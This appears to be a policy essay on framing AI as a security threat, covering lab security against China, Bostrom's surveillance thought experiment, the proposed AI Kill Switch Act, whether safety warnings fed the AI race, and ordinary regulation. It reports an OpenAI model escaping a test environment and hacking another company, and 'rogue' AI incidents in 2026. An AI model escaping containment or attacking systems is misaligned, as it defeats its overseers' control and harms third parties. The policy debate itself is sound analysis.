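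Defending a lab against Chinese intelligence is harder. It costs a great deal and slows research, so companies in a race have reason to put it off, and the government might have to compel them. Congress could do that with an ordinary law. Fear of China might get it passed, but nobody would have to suspend normal procedures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves want to bring AI risks into conventional policymaking over time, so they disagree with Futerman less than it first appears.

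Futerman also doubts whether better security at the labs is good overall. In a comment on his essay, he argued that poor security makes racing more dangerous and less rewarding, which could make a pause more likely. If the United States spent heavily to gain a two-year lead that China could cut to two months by theft, the US government might decide that the race was not worth the money. He was not even sure that giving China the weights of American models would be bad.

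Weak security makes AI development safer only if governments and companies respond to the risk of theft by slowing down. So far they have not, even though the labs' security is weak. Weak security would also undermine an agreement to pause, since a country could steal an advanced model and use it to break out. The case for keeping out criminals and terrorists therefore seems strong. It is less clear that shutting out China completely would make the world safer, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack it.

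### Emergency powers in humanity's name

Safety researchers who call AI a threat to human survival, as many did in a 2023 statement on extinction risk, are also making a securitizing move. If governments accept that AI is such a threat, they may claim exceptional powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

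Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* shows how far this reasoning can go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn one that destroys civilisation by default, but it keeps drawing and can't put a ball back. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. If one person in a million would use it, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 potential bombers, and police who caught 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

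Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing, and strong global governance to stop states from causing similar disasters. He imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records sound and video. He does not recommend building this system now and acknowledges that it could make tyranny easier.

Hobson and Corry's warning about emergency measures taken for humanity's sake applies here. A surveillance system strong enough to stop every bomber could also stop everyone who opposed the people running it, and the resulting dictatorship might be permanent. Bostrom's example is also a poor match for today's most advanced AI. Companies need large data centres to train it, so inspectors could monitor chips instead of people. The example would fit much better if training a dangerous model became cheap enough to do at home.

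Congress has already considered more modest emergency powers. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, developers of the most powerful systems would need a way to switch them off, and the secretary of homeland security could make them use it on a system thought capable of "catastrophic harm" (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

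The bill treats the technology as the threat, but an official could still misuse the power against a company that had angered the government. Rasser notes that some would call the June order retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though his argument does not depend on this. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

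Governments can also develop safety measures without public debate. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its "ad-hoc" approach. By mid-October the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Critics of an AGI Manhattan Project fear this kind of secrecy, which in this case surrounded efforts to make AI safer.

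A campaign to save humanity can crowd out other concerns too. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that the focus on superintelligence pushes democratic governance, corporate accountability and the environment down the agenda. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may accept that tradeoff, but Futerman objects to the same kind of tradeoff in national securitization.

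### Does alarm feed the race?

People who warn that AI could destroy humanity are also telling governments that it could be extremely powerful. An official may believe them about its power, ignore the risk of losing control of it, and decide to build it first. This worry is plausible, since Leo Szilard's fear of a German bomb helped start the American bomb project.

The best evidence comes from the founding of the AI companies. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a commenter from the safety community who says the community's ideas and members played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter would have felt better about a world without any of the three. An essay in Salon (2024) goes further, claiming that no group has done more than the "AI doomers" to accelerate the race to AGI. In 2023, Sam Altman said something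 similar about Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of the danger, and credited him with helping DeepMind get funding.

The comment is more credible because it is an admission against the writer's own side, although Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic and the Salon essay is a polemic. It is much harder to say how far the safety community sped up AI development. Computers were getting faster and technology companies had commercial reasons to invest in AI, so other people might have founded similar labs a few years later.

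Surveys give mixed results. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, not less, as the researchers had expected. Some respondents may have thought their own country needed AI because it was dangerous. But the survey can't show that fear caused this support, and belief in AI's benefits predicted support more strongly than seeing AI as risky did.

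Another survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. The two results are compatible, since a person can want both strict rules for companies and powerful AI for the army, a combination many supporters of a national project would welcome.

The alarm of 2026 has mostly led to calls for restraint. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll taken after that summer's incidents with "rogue" AI, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. Members of Congress proposed kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. The public and lawmakers had seen AI systems misbehave, whereas the founders of the early labs were mostly reacting to a prediction. Warnings may therefore be less likely to encourage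 a race when they come with evidence that developers can't control what they build.

### Three ways of speaking about AI

The table compares the main framings by what each tends to support and how it can fail.

| | The rival is the threat | AI is a threat to everyone | AI is a risk to manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies it supports | Crash programmes, military AI, export controls, protection of weights | A pause, a ban on superintelligence, international inspections, shutdown powers | Testing, audits, incident reports, liability |
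| Who can act | One government, quickly | The leading AI powers together, though one state can start | Regulators, courts, companies and standards bodies |
| How it fails | It provokes the rival and makes caution look like surrender | Governments disagree, or use the emergency to gain power | Rules arrive too late, or people come to accept a growing danger as normal |

The second framing depends most on cooperation, but the public in the two leading AI powers is not demanding it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

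A security framing does not determine policy by itself. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China all describe AI as a security problem but respond with different policies because their institutions work differently.

Some proposals combine the security and safety framings. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, appeals to decades of national security experience to support mostly ordinary regulations, but treats the technology itself as the hazard. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and independent examiners would check the safeguards.

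Yoshua Bengio, in a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, also takes the threat from hostile states seriously. But he warns that addressing one danger without the others could be a "monumental mistake", because racing to beat an adversary could make dictatorship or loss of control more likely. Whether a security policy serves safety therefore depends on how it affects the other dangers as well as the one it is meant to address.

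### Is ordinary regulation enough?

Some experts want to avoid emergency language altogether. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that visions of paradise and apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he argues that the real dangers come from ordinary organisations, such as armies that trust automation too much or start wars they wrongly expect AI to win. He put the chance of AGI in the near future at about zero. That estimate is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026, but the organisational problems remain whether or not he is right about AGI.

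Ordinary regulation also has tools for dangerous technology. ARI's *After Mythos* describes the safety case, which aviation and energy regulators already use. In a safety case, the developer explains why a system is safe, gives evidence, and lists its assumptions and unknowns. Another bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give authority over advanced models to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors argue AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

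The main objection is that these tools may be too slow. If a new rule takes two years and companies release a major model every four months, six generations of models will appear before the rule takes effect. Bengio warns of this gap between the speed of AI development and the time it takes to create safeguards or treaties. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), recent models are exposing the limits of both current tests and American governance.

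As a compromise, Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security risks of advanced models, with emergency powers suited to AI and protections against political interference and capture by industry. The agency could require a limited fix, whereas in June the government could only use an export control. Legislators would debate the agency's powers in advance, and officials could still act within days.

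That would answer much of the objection about speed for dangers that regulators can recognise and undo, such as a flaw in a released model. It would help less if an intelligence explosion happened inside a lab before outsiders knew about it. To handle that case, the agency would need access to a company's internal models and the power to stop a training run. Those powers would reach much further into private companies than ordinary product regulation does, so Congress might grant them only if it already believed the danger was existential.
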